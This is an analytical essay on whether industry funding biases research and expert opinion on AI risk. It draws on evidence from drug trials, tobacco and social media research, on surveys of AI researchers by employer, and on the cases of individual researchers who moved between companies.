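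Declarations of interest largely miss the effects of selection and agenda-setting, because they cover particular speakers and studies, while these effects depend on which people companies did not fund and which studies nobody carried out. The usual safeguards have the same limit. Holman and Bruner argue that a field could perfectly follow guidelines calling for freedom to publish, protection for whistleblowers, varied sources of funding and outside oversight, and still drift towards the industry's view. Abdalla and Abdalla favour a stronger remedy from medical ethics, sequestration, which means ending or sharply reducing financial relationships between researchers and industry. In AI, that would also cut many researchers off from the models they want to study. Holman and Bruner propose more narrowly that public funders should disregard company-paid work when they decide which researchers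 deserve a grant.

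## Do company-funded studies reach friendlier conclusions?

In medicine, trials paid for by drug companies favour the company's product about a quarter more often than other trials do. Most medical trials name their funders and test similar things in similar ways, which has helped researchers measure this funding effect since the mid-1990s. Studies of AI risk are much harder to compare, so most of the evidence comes from other fields.

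### Drugs and medical devices

In 2017 Andreas Lundh and four colleagues pooled the medical evidence for Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews health research. Their review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, covers 75 papers that each compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with studies that had other sponsors. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers included more than 8,000 trials.

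| What the reviewers compared | Papers | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on whether the product works favour the sponsor | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Results on harms favour the sponsor | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 13 | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

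A risk ratio of 1.27 means that sponsored studies had a favourable result 27% more often. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

In the Cochrane review, company-sponsored trials did about as well as others on the standard checks for bias, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random and kept track of them afterwards. They did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who is getting which treatment. The reviewers concluded that the usual tools for assessing bias cannot explain why sponsored trials reach friendlier conclusions.

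In *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, had suggested also looking for a funder's influence in how researchers frame the question, how they conduct the study, and whether they publish it. For example, a company could test its drug against too low a dose of a rival drug and do everything else properly. Similarly, someone reading an AI company's safety tests could confirm that the company had run each one properly and still not notice that it had chosen easy tests.

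Sponsored trials might also succeed more often without any bias, because companies have a lot of money at stake and may pay for large trials only when a drug already looks promising. Nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random, so the reviewers' comparisons can't establish that sponsorship "leads to" better results, as they state. Choosing promising drugs can't explain why sponsored studies' conclusions matched their own results less often, but only six papers support that finding.

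The comparison of harms is the most relevant to safety but has the weakest evidence, which the reviewers rated as very low quality. The review describes the results of sponsored and other studies as "similar", but the interval is so wide that sponsored studies may have reported reassuring results on harms anywhere from a third less often to nearly three times as often as other studies. The review shows that company trials report a product's benefits more favorably, but leaves open whether they also understate its harms.

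More recent trials show a similar pattern. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, Siena and colleagues (2023) looked at 409 industry-sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by companies and 80% of those with mixed funding. These figures include no fully independent trials, so they can't be compared directly with the Cochrane result.

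### Reviews of the evidence on passive smoking

A professor who tells a newspaper that AI is safe is usually summing up other people's evidence, which is more like writing a review article than running a clinical trial. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined how company ties affect such articles in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998).

Barnes and Bero collected 106 reviews, published between 1980 and 1995, of whether passive smoking is harmful. Two assessors, who knew neither the study's hypotheses nor who had written the reviews, rated the reviews' quality and classified their conclusions. Barnes and Bero then identified which authors had taken money from the tobacco industry or joined in activities it sponsored. Of the 31 reviews by these authors, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other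 75.

Barnes and Bero found that the odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were about 88 times higher if an author had an industry tie, after adjusting for article quality, peer review, topic and year. The confidence interval is wide, from 16 to 477, because only two reviews by authors with industry ties found harm, but even the low end is far larger than the effect in drug trials.

The US Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences had both concluded by 1986 that second-hand smoke caused disease, but the evidence left some room for disagreement. Bero recounts that a large European study published in 1998 found 16% more lung cancer among non-smokers married to smokers, an increase small enough for critics to blame on other causes.

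The same pattern appears on a much smaller scale in reviews of artificial sweeteners and weight. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* found favourable results in three of four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry, compared with one of 23 others. About the same share of reviews in each group had serious flaws in method. Four sponsored reviews are too few to estimate the size of an effect.

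Barnes and Bero could not tell whether tobacco money had changed any reviewer's mind. The industry may have sought out reviewers who already doubted the danger, and its own documents show that it searched extensively.

### What the tobacco documents revealed

In 1954, the heads of the largest US tobacco companies set up the committee that became the Council for Tobacco Research, on the advice of the public relations executive John W. Hill. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill argued that supporting science would serve them better than avoiding it, because they could use it to sow doubt. That year the companies also ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with those who protect public health.

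The evidence that lawyers controlled the council's grants comes from company documents that whistleblowers leaked in the 1990s, before lawsuits forced the release of millions more. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (Bero, Barnes and colleagues, 1995) used the early leaks and found that scientific merit had played little role in the industry's choice of outside projects, contrary to what the companies had told the public.

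Law firms that worked for the cigarette makers also funded research directly. Bero lists projects on whether genes, stress or low-protein diets might explain illnesses that others blamed on smoking. Notes from a 1988 industry meeting in London describe a plan to set up teams of scientists around the world to review the literature or do new research on second-hand smoke "to keep the controversy alive". In a 1986 memo, a lawyer at Brown & Williamson advised its parent company to stop producing information abroad that could help people suing it.

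Some of the scientists disagreed. One, a researcher named Seltzer, told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that the council had supported all kinds of research, including some that went against the companies' interests. He may well have been right, but a funder can support plenty of inconvenient research and still use the rest to mislead. The newspaper also reported that a 1980 position paper against a California smoking measure quoted several industry-funded scientists as debunking the dangers of second-hand smoke but did not mention who had funded them.

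In 2006 a US federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the tobacco companies had conspired to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. The Los Angeles Times reported that she felt bound by an appeals court to impose only minor sanctions. The companies said neither the law nor the trial evidence supported the ruling. A 1998 legal settlement had already dissolved the research council, and according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*, Kessler banned the companies from recreating it.

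Bero worked on the Cochrane review, the study of passive-smoking reviews and the analysis of the documents, so these sources are less independent of one another than they look. Her tobacco research also received funding from the American Cancer Society, which campaigns against smoking. The blinded assessors in the 1998 study and the companies' own memos are good reasons to doubt that bias produced her findings.

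### Social media research

Social media research is a closer comparison for AI, because its researchers also need the companies' data. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) estimated how many industry ties go undisclosed in 295 papers, by 1,210 authors, from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They searched public records to see whether each author had been funded by, worked for or done joint research with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They counted ties that fell within the three to five years covered by the journal's rules on competing interests.

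About half the papers (49%) had at least one author with such a tie, but only 20% gave any sign of one, even in the acknowledgements or the authors' affiliations. In roughly 29% of the papers, which UC Irvine reported as "nearly one-third", readers couldn't have learned about the tie from the paper. Authors declared no competing interests in 227 papers, and 42% of these had a tie too.

The definition of a tie is broad. The most common tie was earlier collaboration with a company's employees, which some scientists wouldn't think of declaring, and a tie to Microsoft counts even if the paper is about Facebook. But public records miss a lot of company funding. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of the journals' academic editors, public sources had picked up only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The researchers have not released their data, because it would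 identify individuals, so nobody else can recheck their classifications. They do declare their own ties, including one author's part in a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018.

Company support was highly concentrated. Only 21% of the authors had a company tie, and the most connected tenth accounted for 79% of the years of funding and collaboration. Authors with six or more papers in the sample almost always had a tie. Selection by funders would produce this pattern, but so would companies approaching already famous scientists. Papers with ties got about twice as much attention as those without, including in news stories and policy documents.

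About a third of the academic editors also had ties, as did 30% of the 82 peer reviewers whose names were public. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that 80% of the papers had a tied author, editor or reviewer. The estimate assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the named ones and that each paper had two reviewers.

To see whether researchers with ties studied different things, they sorted the papers into five groups by shared references. In three groups (mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis), the share of papers with ties was close to the overall average. Ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation. Much of that research consisted of experiments on why users pass on false headlines. Ties were unusually rare in research on platform dynamics, which covers how information spreads through a network and is more likely to reveal harm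 caused by the platform.

A company would have reason to prefer research that looks for the problem in its users. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't show that companies redirected anyone, since researchers already interested in such questions may have attracted the funding. They also didn't compare findings within a topic, so the study doesn't show whether a team with Meta money would find less harm than another team running the same experiment on false headlines. The study measured a difference in subject matter, which is a weaker result than the one in medicine.

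### AI research

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) counts company-funded papers and compares how papers with different funding cite and are cited.

| | Company-funded | Funded by public bodies or non-profits | No funder named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 4,801 | 25,190 | 19,820 |
| Median citations | 86 | 44 | 10 |
| Mean citations | 304 | 171 | 49 |
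| Share of outgoing citations that go to the ten most-cited fields | 77% | 75% | 72% |
| Mean age of the papers cited, in years | 4.8 | 4.9 | 5.0 |

Company-funded papers get about twice as many citations as publicly funded ones. One likely reason is that companies build tools the whole field uses, such as Meta's PyTorch software for building AI models, and researchers cite the papers that introduced them.

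The gap looks wider when Gnewuch and Ruas compare highly cited papers, which made up 12% of company-funded papers and 4% of publicly funded ones. These percentages appear to be each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. The h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each, so a company-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as highly cited, while a publicly funded one needed 893. The medians are a fairer comparison. Gnewuch and Ruas also write that funding explains 13.3% of the variation in citations, but they report a correlation of 0.133, which would mean it explains less than 2%.

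The "insularity" in their title is modest too. Company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers only slightly more than average, and the other two groups had a stronger tendency to cite papers from their own group. The differences in subject and in the age of the papers cited are also small.

These figures don't show whether, or how much, company money makes research more reassuring, because Gnewuch and Ruas, Bosten and Kleinberg, and Hagendorff and Meding did not sort papers by what they concluded about risk. For now, the belief that AI safety research has a funding effect is a reasonable inference from other fields.

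Barnes and Bero's method would work for AI research. Researchers could gather articles that assess some AI risk, have assessors classify the conclusions without seeing the authors' names, and only then look up who had company ties. A gap as large as the one in the passive-smoking reviews would show up with fewer than ten articles in each group. Detecting a gap like the one in drug trials would take many more. If half of independent articles were reassuring and the risk ratio was 1.27, a study would need about 210 articles in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual significance level.

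Studying specific reassurances requires a different design, in which the developer and an outside team examine the same model for the same danger. The outside team would have to choose its own tests, since a difference between the two teams' findings could come from the choice of test. It would also need permission to publish whatever it found, or the comparison would include only the findings the developer was willing to release.

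### How far the comparison with tobacco holds

*The Grey Hoodie Project*, by Abdalla and Abdalla, is built on a comparison between technology companies and the tobacco industry. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, that industry's secret effort to recruit scientists. Abdalla and Abdalla say they chose tobacco because its history is so well documented that researchers can learn from it what to look for, and because most people already find tobacco money in universities repellent, so the comparison makes people look harder at technology money.

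Abdalla and Abdalla arrived at the second reason when they presented early versions of the paper and well-meaning academics insisted that peer review would protect the field. They reply that biology and public health had peer review too. In *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri (2025) explain that peer review wasn't enough because research intended to distract from a product's harms can be technically sound, which leaves even the best reviewer with nothing to object to.

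Relying on readers' disgust at tobacco funding has a drawback, though. People despise that funding largely because of what the tobacco companies' documents proved, and nobody has proved the same about AI companies. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledged in 2021 that no litigation had exposed the technology companies' files. They also acknowledged that most people think the technology industry has done more good than harm, and that a death from smoking is far easier to point to than damage done by an algorithm. Sometimes a technology company only supplies a tool, such as facial recognition, that somebody else uses.

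The biggest difference from the tobacco industry is that the heads of several leading AI companies have warned openly that their technology could be catastrophic, whereas tobacco companies accepted the dangers of smoking in private and denied them in public for decades. Whatever the AI companies' motives, they are not hiding that particular danger. Their archives also couldn't show that they had known all along whether the technology would be catastrophic. Tobacco companies could learn from existing studies that smoking caused cancer, but nobody has comparable evidence about AI systems that don't exist yet.

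The tobacco comparison works better for harms that a company can already observe. Abdalla and Abdalla cite a 2020 news report that Facebook had ignored its own research showing that its algorithms divided users. An AI company could similarly hold unpublished test results, or data on how its chatbot affects its heaviest users, and a lawsuit might uncover something like the tobacco files.

Gilmore and colleagues defend the comparison with tobacco by arguing that the conflict is between a company's duty to make a profit and the public's interest, so it exists in every industry. On their account, the product determines only how much harm follows if nobody deals with the conflict. This persuasively explains why AI companies have a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that the conflict will distort research as badly as it did in tobacco, where the product had few benefits and the companies'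 survival depended on doubt about its harms.

Drug companies are probably a closer match for AI companies. They sell products that many people need, they hold much of the evidence about those products, and most of their research is competent. If the resemblance holds, AI companies' safety studies will tend to be somewhat too favourable in ways that checks on method don't catch. An effect like the one the Cochrane reviewers measured can arise unintentionally, so even a complete archive of company emails might not reveal it.

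## Do researchers at AI companies rate the risks lower than others do?

Opinions are easier to compare than studies, because researchers with different employers can answer the same survey question. If company money makes researchers more reassuring, company staff should on average rate the risks lower than professors do. Three surveys of AI researchers allow at least some comparison by employer. The differences are small and not all in the expected direction, but few respondents work at the companies that build the most advanced models.

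### A survey of 111 experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives the most detailed breakdown. P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published papers at NeurIPS, and 111 replied. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table shows the average scores for the seven statements that relate to risk.

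| Statement | Industry | Academics | AI safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 3.57 | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 3.50 | 3.09 | 2.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.71 | 3.95 | 4.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 2.93 | 3.18 | 1.86 |
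| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 2.71 | 2.93 | 1.29 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 1.86 | 2.29 | 2.14 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.36 | 3.35 | 3.71 |

People in industry were slightly less worried about the risks than academics on the first three statements, and slightly more worried on the next three. They were even less likely than the safety researchers to call safety work a waste of time.

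These averages come from very few people. Field gives the industry share of the sample as 16.3%, which would be 18 of 111. But 18 whole-number scores can't average 2.93, since a total of 52 gives 2.89 and a total of 53 gives 2.94. All the industry averages are possible with a group of 14, and all the safety researchers' averages are possible with a group of seven. The groups are probably smaller because only 87 respondents reached the last third of the survey.

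With 14 people, the gap of 0.30 on whether catastrophic risks are overstated means little. If one of them had answered "strongly disagree" instead of "strongly agree", the gap would have almost disappeared. Allowing for chance, the data are consistent with industry researchers scoring anywhere from 0.4 points lower than academics to 1 point higher. Field would have needed about 250 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a real gap of 0.30.

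The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is too large to be chance, even with seven people. But Field recruited most of them through an AI safety fellowship that also supported the survey. People who think the dangers are overstated rarely choose that career, so the safety researchers' scores reflect who goes into the field more than who pays them.

Field attributes scepticism to unfamiliarity. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. People who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, since someone who finds the danger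 far-fetched has little reason to read about it.

### The University College London survey

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) had a much larger sample. In June and July 2024, a University College London (UCL) team invited 99,516 researchers who had written AI preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, to take a survey, and analysed 4,260 responses. About 23% of respondents worked in industry or government, so the sample included fewer than 1,000 company researchers, but that is enough to detect fairly small differences.

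Company researchers were more likely than others surveyed to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. This is the survey's best evidence that researchers' views vary with who employs them, though O'Donovan and colleagues show the gap in a chart without stating its size in the text. The question is also an imperfect measure of how researchers rate the risks, because someone could think a catastrophe fairly likely and still believe that the public worries too much about the wrong things.

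The sectors agreed on several other questions. Similar shares thought that most people don't understand the potential risks, and that computer scientists are the best placed to understand them. Among company researchers, 43% said that companies should need creators' explicit permission to train AI on their text and images, compared with 47% of academics. That difference was not statistically significant.

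The team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories. Only 3% named existential risk. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes that this share was about the same in companies and universities. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam points out that a larger group, 4%, worried about whether people could control advanced AI.

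Company researchers named hype as a concern more often than academics did (7% against 4%), and jobs too (9% against 7%). Almost none of them named the environment, compared with 2% of academics. The lack of environmental concern fits the suspicion that pay shapes opinion, because training large models takes a lot of electricity. The greater concern about jobs doesn't fit it, because job losses are among the most common complaints about these companies' products. But the jobs result may be due to chance, since with 51 categories, two or three would be expected to differ between any two groups at the usual significance level by chance alone. The hype result could mean several things, as one respondent in that category complained both about people who oversell AI and about people who treat it as evil.

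These differences are all small compared with the gap between researchers and the public. In an official 2023 survey, 28% of the UK public thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, against 9% of researchers. Another 54% of researchers saw more benefits than risks, and 33% thought the two were roughly equal (Tech Brew, 2025).

Professors of AI have a stake in the field too, and many have company ties, so comparing researchers by employer may understate the effect of money. If any company tie, whether a salary or a grant, made a researcher 20 percentage points more likely to give a reassuring answer, and half the academics had such a tie, the gap between company researchers and academics would be only 10 points. To measure the full effect, a survey would have to separate academics with company ties from those without, whereas O'Donovan and colleagues compared people by where they worked.

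### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group concerned with existential risk, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences four times since 2016. The latest results came out in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, gives a detailed account. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses. It analysed 1,580 of them after excluding those from people it had invited by mistake.

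The respondents estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The average answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more.

Portfolio reports no split by employer for this round. For the 2023 round of 2,778 researchers, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reports medians of at least 5% for both industry and academic respondents. So company researchers in that sample did not, as a group, dismiss the danger. But the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. Two groups can both have a median of 5% even if far more people in one answered 20%.

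AI Impacts also believes that its latest sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on. The other two surveys probably have the same weakness. Field's "industry" group included engineers at any kind of company, and O'Donovan and colleagues could only invite people who had posted papers. Reassurances matter most when they come from the employees who decide whether a new model is safe to release, and these surveys provide little evidence about those employees.

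The two larger surveys have also drawn criticism, partly from each other's teams. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they could predict the future and hides how uncertain they are. AI Impacts replies that even rough guesses are informative, because people had often claimed that nobody in the field was worried. It also criticises the UCL survey for its 4% response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey, but the 4,260 people they analysed were 4.3% of those invited.

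With response rates this low, worried people could easily be overrepresented. AI Impacts checked for this in 2023 by looking only at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people. Their median was also 5%. This is good evidence that the result did not come from people who were already very worried, though it doesn't show how the people who never replied would have answered.

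### Why the wording moves the answers

Only 3% of researchers in one survey named existential risk as their main worry, while 51% in the other gave it a probability of at least 10%. Both results can be true, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The news site Cybernews got both kinds of answer from one group of 103 researchers in 2026. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century, but the largest group, 38%, named malicious use by people as the main danger of the next ten years.

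Smaller changes in wording also affect people's answers. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), every respondent answered the first question in the table below and one of the other three, chosen at random.

| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Share who answered 10% or more |
|---|---|
| The chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI is "extremely bad", as one of five outcomes that add up to 100% | 38% |
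| The chance that AI causes human extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 41% |
| The same, with no time limit | 47% |
| The same, with no time limit, because people are unable to control AI | 51% |

People asked about a catastrophe from loss of control gave higher figures than people asked about a catastrophe from any cause, though the narrower event can't be more probable. Each person saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves. Mentioning a cause probably made the danger easier to imagine.

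The format of the answer may affect estimates even more. AI Impacts cites a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which one group first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then gave their estimates in the form "1 in X". That group's estimates of the risk of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those given as percentages. AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its own figures, because it knows of only one such result and because people in its surveys who had thought a lot about the subject gave estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of people who had not.

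Definitions of catastrophe also vary. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. But their definition included any loss of more than $100 billion, which is far less severe than extinction.

Comparing researchers' answers across employers is difficult because the same words can mean different things to people in different jobs. Whether someone agrees that catastrophic risks are "overstated" depends on whose statements they have in mind. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that the risks were overstated, and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both. An engineer whose colleagues talk constantly about superintelligence might call the risks overstated, while a professor who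 has heard fewer such predictions might not, even if both rate the risks equally high. Asking researchers for the probability of a clearly defined event would make their answers easier to compare.

### The certainty trough

O'Donovan and colleagues designed their survey with an idea from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie in mind. MacKenzie studied how people judged the accuracy of nuclear missiles. Engineers who built the guidance systems knew the weak points in the tests and had doubts. People who relied on the missiles or promoted them, without having built them, were much surer. Opponents of the programme also had doubts. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology, the line starts high, dips and then rises. MacKenzie called the dip the certainty trough.

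If AI follows the same pattern, executives, salespeople and businesses that build products on someone else's model will be the most confident that the technology is under control, and the researchers who train and test the models will be less sure. If pay alone determined what people said, both groups would reassure the public.

Some researchers at AI companies do express serious doubts about AI's safety. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on making AI systems act as people intend, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also said at least 10%, a risk he considers absurdly high. According to *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within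 three years if governments don't regulate AI and companies don't agree to slow down.

These are a few outspoken people, whereas the trough is a claim about what is typical. Nanda spoke in the Palisade Research interviews, whose organisers call their sample unrepresentative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. They approached people through their own contacts, and safety teams are overrepresented. So these employees may have been worried before any company hired them.

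The UCL survey doesn't test the idea properly either. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that the researchers closest to the technology are the most uncertain, but they didn't sort respondents by how closely they work with advanced models or ask respondents how sure they were of their opinions. A better test would be to ask model developers, sales staff and customers of the same company how confident they are that a given safety test would catch a dangerous fault.

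Hubinger later said that the risk from the models available today remains low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. He may well be right, but conflicts of interest are a greater concern with this reassurance than with his warning about future systems, because it covers products that Anthropic sells now.

### Four people who changed employer

Surveys compare researchers at AI companies with other researchers, and the two groups may have disagreed about the risks before anyone hired them. Following the same person from job to job avoids this problem. If researchers' views depend on who pays them, those views should shift when they change employers.

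Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, worked at Google from 2013 to May 2023. In March 2023, while still there, he told CBS that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity. When he left, he told *The New York Times* that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He also said that Google had acted very responsibly, and that he had left so he could talk about the dangers without considering how this affected the company. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

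Hinton changed his mind while Google was still paying him, which counts against the idea that his salary determined his beliefs. But his salary seems to have affected how freely he spoke. Anyone relying only on his public statements before May 2023 would have underestimated how worried he was.

Yann LeCun's views have barely changed. In December 2023, while at Meta, he put the probability of an AI catastrophe below 1%, in a post that Field summarises as "effectively zero". Ten months later, he called the idea that AI threatens people "complete B.S." He has since left Meta to run his own AI company, and he still argues that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence.

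LeCun's views stayed the same after he left Meta, which is some evidence that Meta's money had not shaped them. He also played down the prospects of language models while Meta was spending heavily on them, which a company mouthpiece would be unlikely to do. The evidence of his independence would be stronger if he had moved to a job with no stake in AI, but he left to start another AI company. His new firm is betting on a different kind of system, so he gains if investors believe that language models are a dead end. As at Meta, he would lose if alarm about AI in general led to strict regulation.

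Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio. Both worked for large technology companies for about a decade, but they came to opposite conclusions about how dangerous AI is.

Daniel Kokotajlo was worried about AI before he joined OpenAI in 2022, having worked for organisations that study long-term risks. He left in 2024, saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. That June he told *The New York Times* that he saw a 70% chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. SMARTmania, citing *The Verge*, reports that he now expects a superintelligence to have almost godlike power and probably to be under nobody's control. Working at OpenAI doesn't seem to have reduced his worry. He now has an interest in the risks being rated high, because he leads a non-profit known for its forecasts of rapid and dangerous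 progress in AI.

Jacob Coxon trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic for three years before he resigned in September 2026. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He became a public figure only when he resigned, so there are few earlier statements of his to compare. But he says his former colleagues speak differently in public and in private. International Business Times quotes him as saying that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", although he hears the same people express fear privately.

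If Coxon is right, a conflict of interest can change what people say without changing what they believe, as apparently happened with Hinton. An anonymous survey would then show little difference between employers, even if company staff were much more reassuring in public. But Coxon is one former employee describing private conversations, and nobody who wasn't part of them can check the account.

Coxon also said that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well. Both companies pay researchers in salary and equity, so pay does not explain such a difference well. More likely, the two companies attract different people, or staff adopt their colleagues' opinions.

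### Why leavers make a biased sample

People who resign and speak out are a small and unusual group. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees are very worried about its technology. In a year, 20% of the worried employees and 5% of the others leave, which is 20 and 45 people. If a quarter of the worried leavers and 1% of the others then go to the press, over 90% of the leavers the public hears from will be very worried, compared with 10% of the staff.

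People who leave on bad terms may exaggerate the risks, while others may say nothing because of non-disparagement agreements like the one OpenAI used to have, or because they hope to work in the industry again. A resignation over safety can show that an insider was worried, and a long list of them shows that the worry isn't limited to one or two unusual employees, but resignations can't show what share of the staff agrees.

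Researchers who join companies would make a better test. There are many more of them, since most new PhDs in AI now go to industry, and most join without making any public statement about risk. AI Impacts asked overlapping groups of researchers nearly the same questions in 2022, 2023 and 2024. With their permission, it could compare how answers changed among people who moved from a university to a company between rounds and among people who stayed. If company pay shapes belief, the risk estimates of those who moved should fall relative to the others' after the move. If companies instead hire people who worry less, their estimates should already be lower in the earlier round.

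## Are the industry's warnings self-interested too?

Hubinger, Nanda and Coxon warned of catastrophe while AI companies were paying them, or soon after. Several critics of the industry think such warnings serve the companies' financial interests, as reassurances do. If they are right, a listener can't use the industry's warnings to balance its reassurances. The critics make three separate charges: that warnings advertise the product's power (hype), draw attention away from harms AI already causes (distraction), and invite rules that would shut out rivals (regulatory capture, meaning rules that come to serve the regulated companies rather than the public).

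### Hype

Adam Kinzinger, a former US congressman, accuses the industry of hype in *AI Could Be Dangerous* (2026). He argues that when Sam Altman predicts AI will eliminate huge amounts of human work, Altman is telling every investor that they must not miss out. Goble reports in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide* (2026) that Michael Burry, the investor who foresaw the 2008 housing collapse, has called the recent warnings "hype and puffery".

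The charge of self-interest is strongest for warnings about jobs, the example Kinzinger chose. Employers buy software because it can do employees' work, so a prediction of mass job losses is close to a sales pitch. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*.

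Warning that a product could cause human extinction is a strange way to advertise it. The supposed logic, as summarised by Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, is that a machine clever enough to wipe out humanity should have no trouble with a company's office work. But customers also want software that does what they tell it, and most of these warnings are about systems that don't.

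The biggest sellers of AI mostly play down the danger, which counts against the idea that warnings of catastrophe help sell it. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover more hysterical than valid. In 2023 Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was not at all worried about AGI arriving, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips for training AI, compared the technology to a microwave oven. Someone who thinks the warnings are hype can answer that these firms have other products, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had to persuade investors to fund years of losses.

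In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages are risk factors, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. Anthropic wrote that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". US law requires companies to list their risks, and Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common.

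In its IPO filing, Anthropic presents the danger of AI as both a threat to its business and a reason to invest. It warns that a serious safety incident, even one caused by another company's model, could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring stricter regulation. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that the company also suggests it is best placed to deal with AI risk because it takes a "different approach from that of a typical company". Anthropic therefore has a commercial interest in the message that AI is dangerous and Anthropic is careful. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied the public safety documents of leading AI companies and concluded that the way companies write about safety strengthens their legitimacy.

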